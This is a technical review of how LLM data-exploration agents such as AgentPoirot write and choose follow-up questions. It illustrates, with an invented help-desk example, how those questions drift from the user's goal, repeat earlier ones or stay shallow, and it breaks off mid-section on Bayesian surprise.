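# How LLM agents choose follow-up questions when exploring data, and how those questions drift from the user's goal

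## What it means for an agent to explore a dataset

Exploratory data analysis (EDA) is the practice of looking through a dataset to learn what it contains and which questions about it are worth asking, usually before anyone has a fixed hypothesis to test. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who called it "detective work" in *Exploratory data analysis* (1977). The book covers tallies, box plots, smoothed curves and other ways of spotting the unexpected in data.

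Tukey cared more about the attitude behind exploratory data analysis than its techniques. *Rememberances of Things EDA* (Friendly, 2022) traces the movement to a 1962 paper in which Tukey preferred a rough answer to the right question over an exact answer to the wrong one. In the abstract of *We need both exploratory and confirmatory*, Tukey (1980) wrote that "finding the question is often more important than finding the answer." He also called confirmatory analysis, which tests a hypothesis chosen in advance, "easier to computerize". That stayed true for a long time. As *Intent Graph* (Yang and Barrett, 2026) observes, software took over the mechanical steps, such as listing correlations or flagging outliers, while people still decided what to look for and why.

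A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which the model writes code, the program runs it, and the output goes into the model's next prompt. Many such agents only answer questions that a person has already framed, such as how well a straight line fits two columns. An agent that explores must also come up with the questions. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability to carry out a set task "executional intelligence" and the ability to decide what is worth looking into "investigatory intelligence", and points out that most data-science benchmarks test only the former. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, makes nearly the same distinction for scientific research in general and likewise objects that development effort favors execution.

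Exploration tasks differ in how much they leave the agent to decide. At one extreme, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues gives the agent a database and the name of something in it, such as a patient or a company, but no question, goal or step limit. Few people use data this way at work. Yang and Barrett argue that analysts usually start from a business requirement or a stakeholder's question, which makes an otherwise endless search manageable. This report is about agents that fall in between, where the user sets the goal but the agent chooses the questions, so the questions can drift from the goal.

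### One turn of the loop

In an invented example, a manager at a company gives an agent a table of 500 IT help desk incidents from one year, with the instruction "Find imbalances in how incidents are spread across categories." That instruction is the goal, the user's statement of what the exploration is for. The example is modeled on a task in *InsightBench*, a benchmark of 100 business datasets by Sahu, Puri and colleagues (2024). It includes incident tables of the same size, and one of its sample goals is to analyze "the discrepancy and imbalance in the distribution of incidents assigned across categories".

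Before the model writes any question, a short script condenses the table into a schema, which is a description of the columns: their names, types and summary values. For the help desk it might look like this (all figures invented):

| Column | Type | Summary values |
|---|---|---|
| Date opened | date | 2 January to 29 December |
| Category | text | hardware, software, network, database, inquiry |
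| Assigned agent | text | 8 distinct names |
| Time to resolution | number (hours) | minimum 1, maximum 310, mean 62 |

The "assigned agent" is a member of the support staff, not the LLM agent. The schema lists the categories but does not count the incidents in each, so the imbalance the manager asked about is not yet visible.

The model first writes a few root questions using only the goal and the schema, such as "How many incidents fall in each category?" It then writes code to answer this question, and the program runs the code and returns the counts of 290 hardware, 80 software, 60 network, 45 database, and 25 inquiry incidents. The model turns this output into a short written finding, called an insight: "Hardware accounts for 290 of the 500 incidents, more than three times as many as any other category."

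Now the model can do something that it could not do at the start, which is to ask a question that depends on an answer. It receives the goal, the schema, the question and the answer, and writes several follow-up questions. Until the agent picks one of them, they are only candidates:

- Has the monthly number of hardware incidents risen over the year?
- Do a few members of staff handle most of the hardware incidents?
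- Which category takes longest to resolve?
- What percentage of incidents does each category hold?

Another call to the model selects one of the candidate questions. Suppose it selects the question about the monthly number of incidents. The agent runs new code and finds that hardware incidents rose from 12 in January to 36 in December while the other categories stayed flat. It writes new candidates from that insight, and the cycle, called the exploration loop, repeats. A root question and all the follow-up questions that descend from it make up a branch.

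AgentPoirot, the baseline agent that Sahu and colleagues published with their benchmark, works this way. By default, it asks three root questions for breadth and four follow-up questions about each for depth, which gives (4 + 1) × 3 = 15 insights.

Some steps of the loop are much easier to check than others. If the code is broken, Python usually raises an error, and the agent can try again. A poor choice of candidate raises no error, because the code still runs and produces correct numbers, and the loop continues from there. All four candidates above would produce a true answer, but the last would repeat what the agent already has, since the percentages can be calculated from the counts.

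### Where the loop came from

Automated data exploration is older than LLMs. Earlier systems scored possible sequences of operations with a hand-made formula and returned the highest-scoring one. Ma, Ding and colleagues (2023) argue in *InsightPilot* that such tools ignore what the user wants, so an analyst interested in economic factors may receive findings about demographics. They used an LLM to direct the exploration instead.

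InsightPilot still has the model choose from listed options instead of writing its own questions. An "insight engine" that combines three existing statistical tools produces a list of findings. The model picks a finding and then one of four actions to apply to it: understand, summarize, compare or explain. In the paper's illustration, the user asks about trends in mathematics scores. The model picks the finding that scores are rising and has the engine compare schools, which reveals an unusual value for school C in 2020. The model then chooses "explain", and the engine attributes the value to take-home exams. The exploration ends when the model chooses to stop or the text reaches the model's length limit.

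In a user study, four participants with a data-science background rated the answers 4.67 out of 5 for completeness, against 3.54 for OpenAI's Code Interpreter, which tended to answer for only one part of the data. The gap in relevance was narrower, 4.50 against 4.08. Four raters are very few, but it is plausible that an agent that follows up covers more of the data than one that answers once, without necessarily giving more relevant answers.

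*Capture the Flag* (Laradji, Taslakian and colleagues, 2023) tests an Explorer Agent that writes its own questions in plain language instead of choosing them from a menu. The agent writes up to ten questions per round for three rounds and answers each with code. The test meas­ures whether it finds oddities ("flags") planted in a table of Adidas sales. Its prompt calls for questions relevant to the user's goal, but also for questions that "surface anything interesting (trends, anomalies, etc.)", which is a much broader request. A separate prompt is then used to rank the findings by "how surprising each is", and it does not include the goal. This hardly mattered in the experiment, because the goal was "a general overview of the sales for 2021" and almost any finding about sales fits that. With a narrower goal, ranking by surprise could easily put an irrelevant oddity first.

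The paper credits the Explorer Agent with finding two of the three flags, which is somewhat generous. One flag was a tiny profit margin across all retailers in Arizona, but the finding that earned the credit was about the retailer Kohl's and its online sales, and didn't mention Arizona. The agent missed the remaining flag, a single day on which one Los Angeles retailer sold an enormous quantity of men's footwear. Laradji and colleagues attribute this to the agent's habit of asking high-level questions. Results from their comparison agent support this explanation, because they show that the evidence was in the data but the Explorer Agent's questions didn't lead to it. The comparison agent reads through the rows and various subtotals in blocks of fifty instead of writing questions, and it reported an abnormally large sale that the paper counts as the missing flag.

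*InsightBench* came from the same company, ServiceNow, in 2024 and appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. It extended the planted-finding idea from one sales table to 100 datasets, each with a specific goal. It also introduced AgentPoirot, whose question-writing prompts still include the phrase about surfacing anything interesting. Sahu and colleagues say InsightPilot inspired their work, but they could not test against it because neither its code nor its prompts were available. AgentPoirot's prompts are public in full, so readers can trace a bad question back to the wording that may have led to it.

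### Three ways the questions go wrong

Goal drift occurs when an agent's questions move away from the goal it was given, without an instruction to change it. In the help-desk case, the agent finds that hardware incidents dominate, asks who handles them, then asks whether that person has become slower, and ends up reviewing one employee's performance. Ma and colleagues found a different fault in older tools, which never took the user's intent into account. An LLM agent has the goal in its prompt from the start, and each step away from it may look reasonable compared with the one before.

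Redundancy means using steps on questions whose answers add nothing to what is already known. The help-desk agent counts incidents per category, then computes each category's percentage, then asks which category is the largest. Other cases are harder to recognise, because a question can resemble an earlier one and still have a new answer. InsightPilot deletes findings that follow from other findings. The paper's example treats "School A has the highest mathematics score in 2022" as trivial given "School A has the highest mathematics score" and "School A has the highest score in 2022". But it doesn't follow from them, since the school could lead in mathematics because of its scores in other years, and lead in 2022 because of its scores in other subjects.

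Shallow exploration either describes the data without pursuing causes, trends or tests, or stops too early. Here the agent reports that hardware has 290 of the 500 incidents and lists the counts for the other categories, but does not investigate when the excess began or what caused it. The footwear sale that the Explorer Agent missed is a real example of this.

Avoiding one of the three failures can lead to another, so an agent can't avoid them all by being more cautious. Digging into the hardware incidents makes the analysis less shallow, but it also led the agent to one employee's performance. It is debatable whether the question about who handles hardware is part of the manager's goal, since a skewed assignment of staff might help explain the imbalance or might be a separate matter.

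### What the user sees

This matters mainly because the user usually reads a report instead of watching the agent ask its questions. AgentPoirot's last prompt contains the whole history of questions and answers, with an instruction to pick the top three insights that will help reach the goal. On the default settings, this reduces fifteen answers to three insights, and the report omits the questions that led to them. InsightPilot (Ma et al.) also filters near the end, removing repetitive findings and those least similar to the user's question when it prepares the final answer. Filtering at the end makes the report tidier, but by then the agent has already spent steps on the discarded findings that it could have used to ask other questions.

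Each failure is therefore hard for the user to notice. A branch that has drifted yields a correct, well-supported finding about something other than the user's goal. Repeated questions show up only as a report that contains less than fifteen questions should have produced. Shallow work is probably the hardest to notice, because a short list of true statements looks finished. EDA has no formal criterion of completion, as Yang and Barrett note, and an LLM's answer doesn't let the analyst see what it explored, what is missing, or why it took one direction over another. They propose a graph of possible analyses that the analyst can inspect and redirect, but they have not yet tested it with users.

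A second run of the same agent might show the user how much the findings depended on the questions it chose. *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (2026) reports that, for most of the model configurations it tested, unpredictability between runs under identical conditions was a larger risk than sensitivity to changes in the analytical environment. Giving a model more reasoning effort often raised its performance, markedly so for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2, but did not reliably make it consistent between runs. The help-desk manager has the report from only one run. If it says that hardware is the largest category but does not mention the rise from 12 incidents a month to 36, the manager cannot tell whether the agent looked for a trend and found none or never looked for one.

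## How the agent writes its candidate questions

The help-desk agent can look for a trend only if the model first proposes a question about one. In AgentPoirot, the questions the model proposes depend on a few fixed prompts and the material that the program inserts into them at each step.

### From the table to the first answer

The program begins with the schema. According to Sahu and colleagues, it lists each column's name, type, and numbers of distinct and missing values. The schema also gives the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of numeric columns, the first and last dates of date columns, and the top five distinct values of all other columns.

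Each of these facts concerns a single column. The help-desk schema would show that resolution times run from 1 to 310 hours and that the categories include hardware and network, but not whether hardware tickets take longer to resolve than network tickets. So when the model writes a root question about how two columns relate, it is guessing where there might be a finding.

The root-question prompt tells the model that it manages a data science team that "can answer complex questions about the data". It gives some context, the goal and the schema, then lists instructions and limits the number of questions to k, which is 3 by default. It ends with two sample questions about customers, one about their average age and one about the distribution of their ages. The samples are meant to show the output format, but both describe a single column, so a model that copies their content as well as their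 format will start with very simple questions.

The "team" is just more calls to a model. The code prompt contains the goal, the schema, the question and a set of ready-made functions, and it requires "one single simple plot". The code must also save the plotted data in small files, with at most 50 points per axis. The manager-model is therefore encouraged to write complex questions that must be answered with a simple plot. If its question is whether the rise in hardware incidents is more than chance variation, the code can plot the monthly counts, but the prompt doesn't require a statistical test.

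Another prompt turns the plotted data into a one-sentence answer and a separate justification. The follow-up prompt includes the answer but not the justification or the data. In the help-desk example, the agent's first answer gave only the hardware count, so the model receives only that count when it writes follow-up questions, even though the program has stored all five. The model could then write a question about the number of software incidents, because nothing in its prompt shows that the agent already has that number.

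### Two accounts of the fifteen insights

In the paper's main text, AgentPoirot writes n = 4 follow-up questions for each of k = 3 root questions and answers them all, which gives (n + 1) × k = 15 insights. In the appendix, the model writes several follow-up questions, picks one using a selection prompt, answers it, and repeats the cycle from that answer. Four such rounds per root question also produce 15 insights, so we can't tell from the total which description is correct.

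If the agent answers all four follow-up questions, it writes them together from the root question's answer, and no branch goes deeper than two questions. When it instead picks one follow-up per round, each branch is a chain of five questions, made up of the root and four follow-ups, and it writes the last from the answer to the third follow-up.

Most of the evidence suggests that the agent follows a chain, answering one selected follow-up question at a time rather than every candidate. It would not need a selection prompt if it answered them all. On the benchmark's project page, Sahu and colleagues again describe choosing one follow-up question and feeding it back into the code prompt. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, 2026) ran AgentPoirot as a baseline, and its diagram of the agent shows the LLM selecting each question from a set of candidates. *InsightEval*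 (2025), another benchmark, ran the agent for four iterations with three new questions in each, for a total of 12 insights, which is the pattern three parallel chains would produce.

The public code in ServiceNow's *Insight-Bench* repository has separate settings for the number of questions and the depth of a branch, which the usage example sets to 2 and 1. A depth setting would make little sense if every branch had the same two levels. On the chain reading, the "4" in the paper's formula is the number of rounds, and the number of candidates per round is the cap the program writes into the prompt. The help-desk example follows this reading.

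### What the follow-up prompt contains

The follow-up prompt contains five pieces of material:

- some general context
- the goal
- the schema
- the question just answered
- the one-sentence answer to it

The prompt has no slot for findings from the other two branches, or for earlier questions and answers in the same branch. By the third round, it no longer includes the answer to the root question unless the latest answer happens to mention it.

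The instructions are nearly the same as those for root questions. The main addition is a note that the agent has already answered the question shown and must not include a similar one. No other instruction mentions the answer, and none directs the model to explain it, test it or look for exceptions to it. The model has to infer those aims from the words "follow up questions". Models generally understand what a follow-up question is, but a question that ignores the answer completely would still comply with the prompt.

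Each of the remaining instructions is sensible on its own, but one calls for variety in the data rather than in ways of approaching the goal. The list first calls for questions that explore the data and reach the goal. A later line repeats that the questions should be relevant to the goal, but also tells the model to "explore diverse aspects of the data". The help-desk table has only four columns, so a model writing four different questions about it will soon run out of things to ask about categories and turn to staff or resolution times.

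The request to surface anything interesting has the same effect. An unusually slow employee is an anomaly even if the manager didn't ask about staff. The prompt does not rank relevance above interest, so the model must choose between them each time it writes a list of questions.

Requiring that the schema can support an answer stops the model from asking about columns that don't exist, but it also excludes causes that the table doesn't record. Suppose hardware incidents rose because the company bought a faulty batch of laptops in spring. No column mentions laptops, so the model should not ask about them, and the code could not answer if it did. The agent can only use the columns it has to explain the rise, and it might wrongly attribute it to staffing.

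Finally, each question must have a single part, with one question mark and one answer. This makes the code easier to write and the answer easier to fit into a sentence. It also means that a compound question such as "Did hardware incidents rise, and did one person handle the extra ones?" has to become two candidates, and the agent pursues only one candidate per round.

### Four candidates for the help desk

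Suppose the help-desk agent has just found the rise in hardware incidents. The model might now write these four candidates, which are invented like the rest of the example:

1. In which month did hardware first make up more than half of all incidents?
2. Which category has the most incidents over the whole year?
3. Which assigned agent has the longest average time to resolution?
4. Has the average time to resolve hardware incidents risen over the year?

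The first candidate uses the new answer and stays with the imbalance the manager asked about. The second repeats the root question of the branch. The prompt no longer contains that question, so the ban on similar questions doesn't cover it. The selection prompt does list earlier questions, so the agent could still avoid the repeat at that step.

The third candidate adds variety, the schema supports it, and the answer might well be interesting. But it has nothing to do with categories, and the model could have asked it before doing any analysis. The fourth is harder to judge because it follows up on hardware but moves from the number of incidents to how long they take. It might suit a manager who wants to know why the imbalance matters better than one who wants to know where it came from.

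Only the third candidate conflicts with the instruction about relevance, and a model could still count slow staff as part of the imbalance, because the prompt gives no criterion for deciding what is relevant.

*DataSage* (2025), which presents a rival system, criticizes AgentPoirot's questions. Given a sudden fall in gross margin, AgentPoirot asked which category had the largest cost increase, but not whether the fall was concentrated in certain provinces or periods. *DataSage* attributes this kind of failure to writing questions in a single pass from a description of the dataset. AgentPoirot does write its root questions that way, but its follow-up questions draw on an answer. The example is still relevant because asking where and when the margin fell would have been an obvious next step, and nothing in the follow-up prompt specifically calls for it.

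The goal seems to influence the questions despite the competing instructions. Sahu and colleagues replaced each dataset's specific goal with "I want to find interesting insights in this dataset" and ran the agent again. With GPT-4o, the score for matching the annotators' findings fell from 0.60 to 0.40. Some of this drop may come from the scoring method, because the annotators chose their findings with the specific goal in mind, and an agent without that goal could find other things that are equally true. But a drop of a third would be surprising if the goal had no effect on the questions.

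### What other designs give the question writer

Two later systems give the model different material to work from. *QUIS* (Manatkar, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) leaves out both the user's goal and the answers. Hasegawa and colleagues' "Insight Agent" can use everything found so far.

| System | User's goal | Earlier questions | Earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoirot, follow-up prompt | Yes | The latest one | The latest one, in one sentence |
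| QUIS | No | A sample from previous rounds | None |
| Insight Agent | None in the published test | Any | Any |

QUIS deliberately omits the goal because, Manatkar and colleagues argue, an agent with a preset goal may overlook important findings that nobody anticipated. Its question writer works from the schema, sample questions for other tables and a few statistics in plain language. To get these statistics before QUIS writes its main questions, a model proposes simple questions about the table, and the program runs them as database queries and turns the results into sentences.

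Each question comes on a card with a reason for asking it, a quantity to measure and a column to break it down by. For example, the question might be how employee performance has changed over the years, with average performance as the quantity and year as the breakdown. The program then removes questions that are too far in meaning from the schema, too similar to another question, or whose database query returns only one row.

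The one-row filter is meant to remove trivial questions, but the number of rows in an answer is a poor guide to the question's depth. QUIS would discard the best of the four help-desk candidates, "In which month did hardware first make up more than half of all incidents?", because its answer has one row. It would keep the simpler question "How many incidents fall in each category?", which returns five rows.

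QUIS writes its questions over several rounds, usually ten, and puts six earlier cards into each new prompt as examples. To test whether this adds variety, Manatkar and colleagues kept the total output at about 20 samples and varied the number of rounds, from a single round with no earlier cards to many rounds of two samples each. The number of distinct cards rose with the number of rounds. This suggests that showing a model its earlier questions helps it avoid repeating them. AgentPoirot's follow-up prompt shows only the latest question. The test did not measure whether the additional questions were worth asking.

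QUIS does not ask follow-up questions, because the model that writes its questions never receives the answers. Instead, it uses a statistical search to look deeper into the data. Given a card about incidents per month, the search would try subsets of the table, such as hardware incidents only, and check each for a pattern. It could find the rise in hardware incidents without the model writing a question about hardware. But a broad search also finds patterns that arise by chance. QUIS accepts a trend when its p-value is below 0.05, so about five of every 100 subsets with no real trend would pass the test.

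Manatkar and colleagues compared QUIS with a version that chose column pairs by a statistical test instead of having a model write questions. Six people with data analysis experience rated the insights from both versions on three datasets. QUIS scored higher for relevance, clarity and informativeness on two datasets, but the statistical version scored slightly higher on the third, a table of Adidas sales. "Relevance" meant general usefulness, since there was no user goal to compare the insights with. For future work, Manatkar and colleagues propose feeding insights back into the question writer, which would bring QUIS closer to an exploration loop.

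The Insight Agent builds a directed acyclic graph of questions, a network of one-way links that never loop back. A question in this graph can have several parents, whereas AgentPoirot's exploration forms a tree because each follow-up question comes from one earlier answer. The Insight Agent starts with three broad questions and combines their answers into insights. It then writes new questions from one or more insights, including insights from much earlier rounds. The model chooses which insights to combine, and its prompt encourages it to use several when possible.

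Suppose one branch of a help-desk analysis finds that hardware incidents have tripled, and another finds that resolution times rose in the autumn. AgentPoirot's follow-up prompt would contain only one of these findings. The Insight Agent could combine them and ask whether resolution times rose only for hardware. It could also link unrelated findings, because it is encouraged to combine those too.

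Hasegawa and colleagues compared the two agents on six government datasets, including a survey of radon in Canadian homes and an inventory of buildings in Boston. Each dataset came with an expert report, which supplied the gold insights, meaning the findings a good analysis should reach. Each agent produced 12 insights per run, and the scores are averages over five runs. GPT-4o was the judge. The insight score compares each gold insight with the agent's closest match, and the summary score compares the two overall summaries.

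| Model | Insight score: AgentPoirot | Insight score: Insight Agent | Summary score: AgentPoirot | Summary score: Insight Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.283 | 0.315 | 0.359 | 0.405 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.338 | 0.323 | 0.397 | 0.453 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.295 | 0.311 | 0.355 | 0.401 |
| GPT-4o | 0.292 | 0.319 | 0.345 | 0.399 |

The Insight Agent's summaries scored about 0.05 higher than AgentPoirot's with every model. Length can't account for this, because Hasegawa and colleagues had the Insight Agent write summaries as long as AgentPoirot's. The insight scores were closer, differing by 0.015 to 0.032, and AgentPoirot scored higher with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Sahu and colleagues ran AgentPoirot five times on their own benchmark, its insight scores had standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.04, so differences this small may be mostly noise.

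Even the summary result is weak evidence for graphs over trees, because the Insight Agent also has a better way of answering questions. It uses a richer description of the table, retries code that fails and checks the output for problems such as empty charts. In a separate test on questions with known answers, these additions raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 0.310 to 0.393. An agent that answers more questions correctly should produce better insights whether it explores a graph or a tree. Separating the two effects would require repeating the comparison after giving AgentPoirot the same answering tools.

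In one printed example, from the radon survey, the gold insight was that even provinces with low averages had local areas of high risk, such as parts of Ontario. The Insight Agent combined a ranking of provinces with the fact that Ontario had 49 extreme readings, and scored 0.64. AgentPoirot reported that radon levels varied a lot between health regions, and scored 0.49. The Insight Agent's finding illustrates the benefit of combining results, but it also runs to several sentences, while AgentPoirot's prompt limits it to one. A longer text has more chances to match the expert's.

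Hasegawa and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade 280 pairs of insights in more detail, on a scale from 1 to 5. Both agents did fairly well at addressing the expert's topic, less well at making the same argument, and never scored 3 or more for matching the expert's figures. Wrong figures could come from faulty code as easily as from a poor question. Missing the expert's argument on the right topic looks more like a problem with the questions, and access to all earlier findings did not fix it.

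## How one question is chosen from the candidates

After the model writes its candidate questions, AgentPoirot calls it again with the selection prompt to pick the one the agent will answer next. A default run has three branches of four rounds each, so the model makes this choice 12 times. Sahu and colleagues published the full prompt. It opens with the same story used in the follow-up prompt, about a manager and a team of data scientists, and then provides some general context, the goal, the previous questions and the candidates.

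The instructions, only a few lines long, require the model to select one candidate that "will help me reach my goal", to avoid any that is similar to the previous questions, and to output only the index of its choice, counting from 0. Unlike the follow-up prompt, they don't require questions to be interesting or to cover diverse aspects of the data. The only stated reason to prefer one candidate over another is that it helps with the goal, so this step is the agent's best chance to reject a question that has drifted from the goal. But the model can only choose from the list, so if all four candidates have drifted, the next question will too.

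### What the selection prompt leaves out

The selection prompt omits the schema, so the model can't catch any unanswerable candidate that gets past the follow-up prompt. For example, "Which laptop model causes the most hardware incidents?" suits the manager's goal, so a model choosing by relevance could easily pick it, but the table has no column for laptop models. The code would then fail, or it would use another column instead and return a misleading answer.

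The prompt also omits every answer found so far. It includes the question of whether hardware incidents rose, for example, but not the finding that they did. The model therefore can't base its choice on how large or odd the last finding was, or rule out a candidate that an earlier result already settles. The latest answer still affects the choice indirectly, because it was in the prompt for writing the candidates, but earlier answers are in neither prompt.

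The model returns only the index of the question it chose, so the record of a run doesn't show why it chose that question or whether the choice was close. If the agent used a branch to explore staff performance, for example, a developer can't tell whether the model considered that question relevant or just the least repetitive. A written reason would give the developer something to check, though models can give reasons that don't match what drove the choice. Writing the reason before the index might also improve the choice. GPT-4o, the strongest model in Sahu and colleagues' tests, has no separate reasoning stage, so when it returns only an index, it hasn't first compared the candidates in writing.

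An index is also easy to get wrong without anyone noticing. If the model numbers the questions from 1 and the program numbers them from 0, the agent pursues the question after the intended one, and the code runs normally.

The model must pick one of the candidates. It can't reject them all, ask for new ones or end the branch. If the help-desk agent has explained the imbalance by its third question, it still has to ask two more in that branch, and the rule against similar questions pushes those two away from the subject that explained it. The prompt also leaves out candidates from earlier rounds, so a good question that isn't picked comes back only if the model happens to write it again.

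### Running the prompt by hand

Here are the four help-desk candidates again, numbered from 0. The previous questions in the branch are "How many incidents fall in each category?" and "Has the monthly number of hardware incidents risen over the year?"

| Index | Candidate | Helps with the goal? | Similar to a previous question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | In which month did hardware first make up more than half of all incidents? | Yes, it dates the imbalance | Somewhat |
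| 1 | Which category has the most incidents over the whole year? | Yes, but the agent already knows | Yes |
| 2 | Which assigned agent has the longest average time to resolution? | Hardly | No |
| 3 | Has the average time to resolve hardware incidents risen over the year? | Perhaps | In wording, but not in content |

The question at index 0 is the best choice, and a strong model would probably choose it. But the prompt's instructions to help with the goal and to avoid questions similar to earlier ones conflict here. The candidates that help with the goal resemble the earlier questions because those were about the goal too. Only the question about slow staff clearly passes the similarity rule. The prompt doesn't define "similar" or say which instruction matters more, so a model that applied the rule strictly would choose the slow staff question, which has the least to do with categories.

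The missing answers would also have shown the model that hardware rose from 12 incidents in January to 36 in December, while the other categories together stayed at about 17 or 18 a month, so hardware must have passed half of the monthly total during the year. Without these figures, the model can't rule out that the candidate at index 0 rests on a false assumption, because hardware could be the largest category without ever reaching half.

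### Whether the order of the list matters

When the instructions don't determine which question an agent should choose, its choice might depend on something irrelevant, such as a question's position in the list of candidates. Recent studies disagree about how strong this effect is.

Some studies find that models clearly prefer certain positions. *SCOPE* (2025) covers multiple-choice questions with four options, the same number as in the help-desk example. Among the models tested, which are now old, ChatGPT and Llama models, along with Gemini 1.5 Flash, tended to pick the first option most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned toward the third.

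Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, had models return the number of one option from a numbered list of 5 to 160, much as AgentPoirot does. The models favored options near the start of the list, more so as the lists grew. Moving the correct answer further down made it less likely to displace a wrong answer that the model had favored before. Choosing in stages from small groups helped, as did combining the choices from several shuffled orders. With 160 options, each method raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by roughly 20 percentage points. The gains were smaller with shorter lists, so they are weak evidence about choosing among four candidates. The study also used mostly small open models and tasks with exactly one correct answer, whereas a list of follow-up questions has no single correct choice.

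*CCD-Bench* (2025) tests which cultural values a model prefers, using 2,182 dilemmas with ten options each. Across 17 models, an option's position had a negligible effect on the choice by a standard statistical measure, although models slightly favored the first position. For example, when models chose the option representing Confucian Asia, it was first in the list 15.6% of the time, against an expected 10%. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) likewise reports that most models chose fairly evenly across positions in randomly ordered lists of songs, though GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B showed a modest preference for early positions.

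Position bias can have a small average effect and still decide close choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that the bias is concentrated in choices between two options of nearly equal value. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), models chose between two texts presented in both orders. Order alone decided a median of 40% of items per run, with a range of 8% to 84% across runs.

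Follow-up questions are often close in value, so their order probably affects some of AgentPoirot's choices. None of these studies tested follow-up questions, so we don't know how many choices are affected. Sahu and colleagues varied the goal, the type of question, the strength of the planted trend and the temperature (the amount of randomness in the model's output), but not the selection step.

If AgentPoirot's logs showed that the model kept choosing index 0, the first question in the list, this could mean that it prefers the first position or that it tends to write its best question first, since the model writes the list itself. Repeating the call wouldn't separate these explanations, because Sahu and colleagues normally ran the agent at temperature 0, where the same prompt gives nearly the same output each time. Rotating the candidates so that each appears once in every position would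 separate them. With four candidates, this takes 48 selection calls per run instead of 12.

### Scoring each candidate

Other systems have the model score the candidates and pick the one with the highest score. *MedInsightBench* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) does this with an agent that analyzes images of tumor tissue instead of tables. The agent writes root questions from the image and the user's goal, answers them, and writes several follow-up candidates for each. A "Question Selector" scores these and keeps the best one. The agent repeats this for a fixed number of rounds, p, so with r root questions it produces r × (p + 1) insights, as AgentPoirot does.

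An agent could use scores to decide when to stop, for instance when no candidate reaches a minimum, but this one always runs all p rounds. The benefit of scoring is also unclear. When Zhu and colleagues removed the follow-up module, the agent's F1 score, which combines how many expert insights it finds with how accurate its own are, fell from 0.524 to 0.489. But this removed the candidates and the extra rounds along with the selector, so the result supports asking follow-up questions but doesn't show that scoring them works better than asking for an index.

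Nomad, a system for exploring collections of documents and other data, breaks the score into parts. Jia, Kamboj and colleagues (2026), in *Nomad*, use it to choose between hypotheses, which play the same role as candidate questions. The score of a hypothesis is

$$s = w_r r + w_i i + w_d d$$

where r is its relevance to the goal, i is the impact it would have if true, and d is its diversity, meaning how much it differs from the hypotheses Nomad has already explored. The weights w set how much each part counts. A language model grades relevance and impact. The program calculates diversity from text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It finds the explored hypothesis most similar to the new one, and the greater the similarity, the lower the score.

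Jia and colleagues chose weights of 0.5 for relevance, 0.2 for impact and 0.3 for diversity after preliminary experiments. They print the scores for one batch of five hypotheses about global health and development:

| Hypothesis (shortened) | Relevance | Impact | Diversity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Droughts cut power and disrupt vaccine storage | 10 | 10 | 3.80 | 8.14 |
| Fertilizer shortages speed up deforestation | 8 | 9 | 4.41 | 7.12 |
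| Migration to cities worsens rural nutrition | 7 | 1 | 3.35 | 4.70 |
| Poor broadband widens health inequality | 5 | 4 | 4.16 | 4.55 |
| Automated logistics raise the risk of shortages | 1 | 7 | 3.77 | 3.03 |

Diversity has a larger weight than impact, but it made much less difference here. Diversity scores range only from 3.35 to 4.41, so after weighting they can add at most 0.32 points to the gap between two hypotheses. Relevance scores range from 1 to 10 and can add up to 4.5. The fertilizer hypothesis would have won on diversity only if the diversity weight had exceeded 0.62. A developer who sets this weight to 0.3 to prevent repetition may therefore get less protection than they expect.

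The model also scores each hypothesis for relevance and impact relative to the rest of the batch. A 10 may mean only that a hypothesis is the best of five weak ones, which would make the score a poor basis for deciding when to stop.

When the parts of the score vary equally, changing their weights can change which question is chosen. In a hypothetical help-desk case, candidate A asks when hardware began to account for more than half of all incidents, and candidate B asks which member of staff is slowest. On a scale from 0 to 1, A scores 0.9 for relevance, 0.5 for impact and 0.2 for diversity, and B scores 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9.

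| Weights (relevance, impact, diversity) | Score of A | Score of B | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.54 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.68 | 0.24 + 0.12 + 0.18 = 0.54 | A |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 (Nomad's) | 0.45 + 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.61 | 0.20 + 0.12 + 0.27 = 0.59 | A |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.27 + 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.50 | 0.12 + 0.18 + 0.36 = 0.66 | B |

Under Nomad's weights, A wins by only 0.02. If the impact weight stays at 0.2, B wins once the diversity weight exceeds about 0.32, so the choice between the same two questions depends on how much relevance the developer will give up for variety. AgentPoirot's selection prompt involves the same trade-off, but the model makes it anew at each step and leaves no record, whereas a formula keeps it visible and constant. The relevance score still comes from a model, though, and if the model scores slow staff as highly relevant to the imbalance, changing the weights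 won't correct that score.

Nomad also keeps the hypotheses it doesn't choose in a pool under their topic, so it can return to them later. To decide where to look next, it moves down a tree of topics, choosing at each level the least explored topic that still has unused hypotheses. Much of its variety probably comes from this rule rather than from the diversity score.

### Choosing by surprise

These selectors all judge a question before the agent answers it. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how much each answer changed the model's beliefs, and uses that to decide which earlier result to build on. It has no user goal and is designed for scientific datasets where nobody has posed a question yet.

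Its measure is called Bayesian surprise. For each hypothesis, the program asks the model 30 times whether it is true, runs an analysis of the data, and then asks another 30 times with the results in the prompt. The program turns the first set of replies into a probability distribution for the model's belief before the analysis (the prior). It then combines both sets into a distribution for the belief afterward (the posterior). Bayesian surprise is the distance between them:

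$$\text{surprise} = D_{KL}(\text{posterior} \parallel \text{prior})$$

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero when they are identical.

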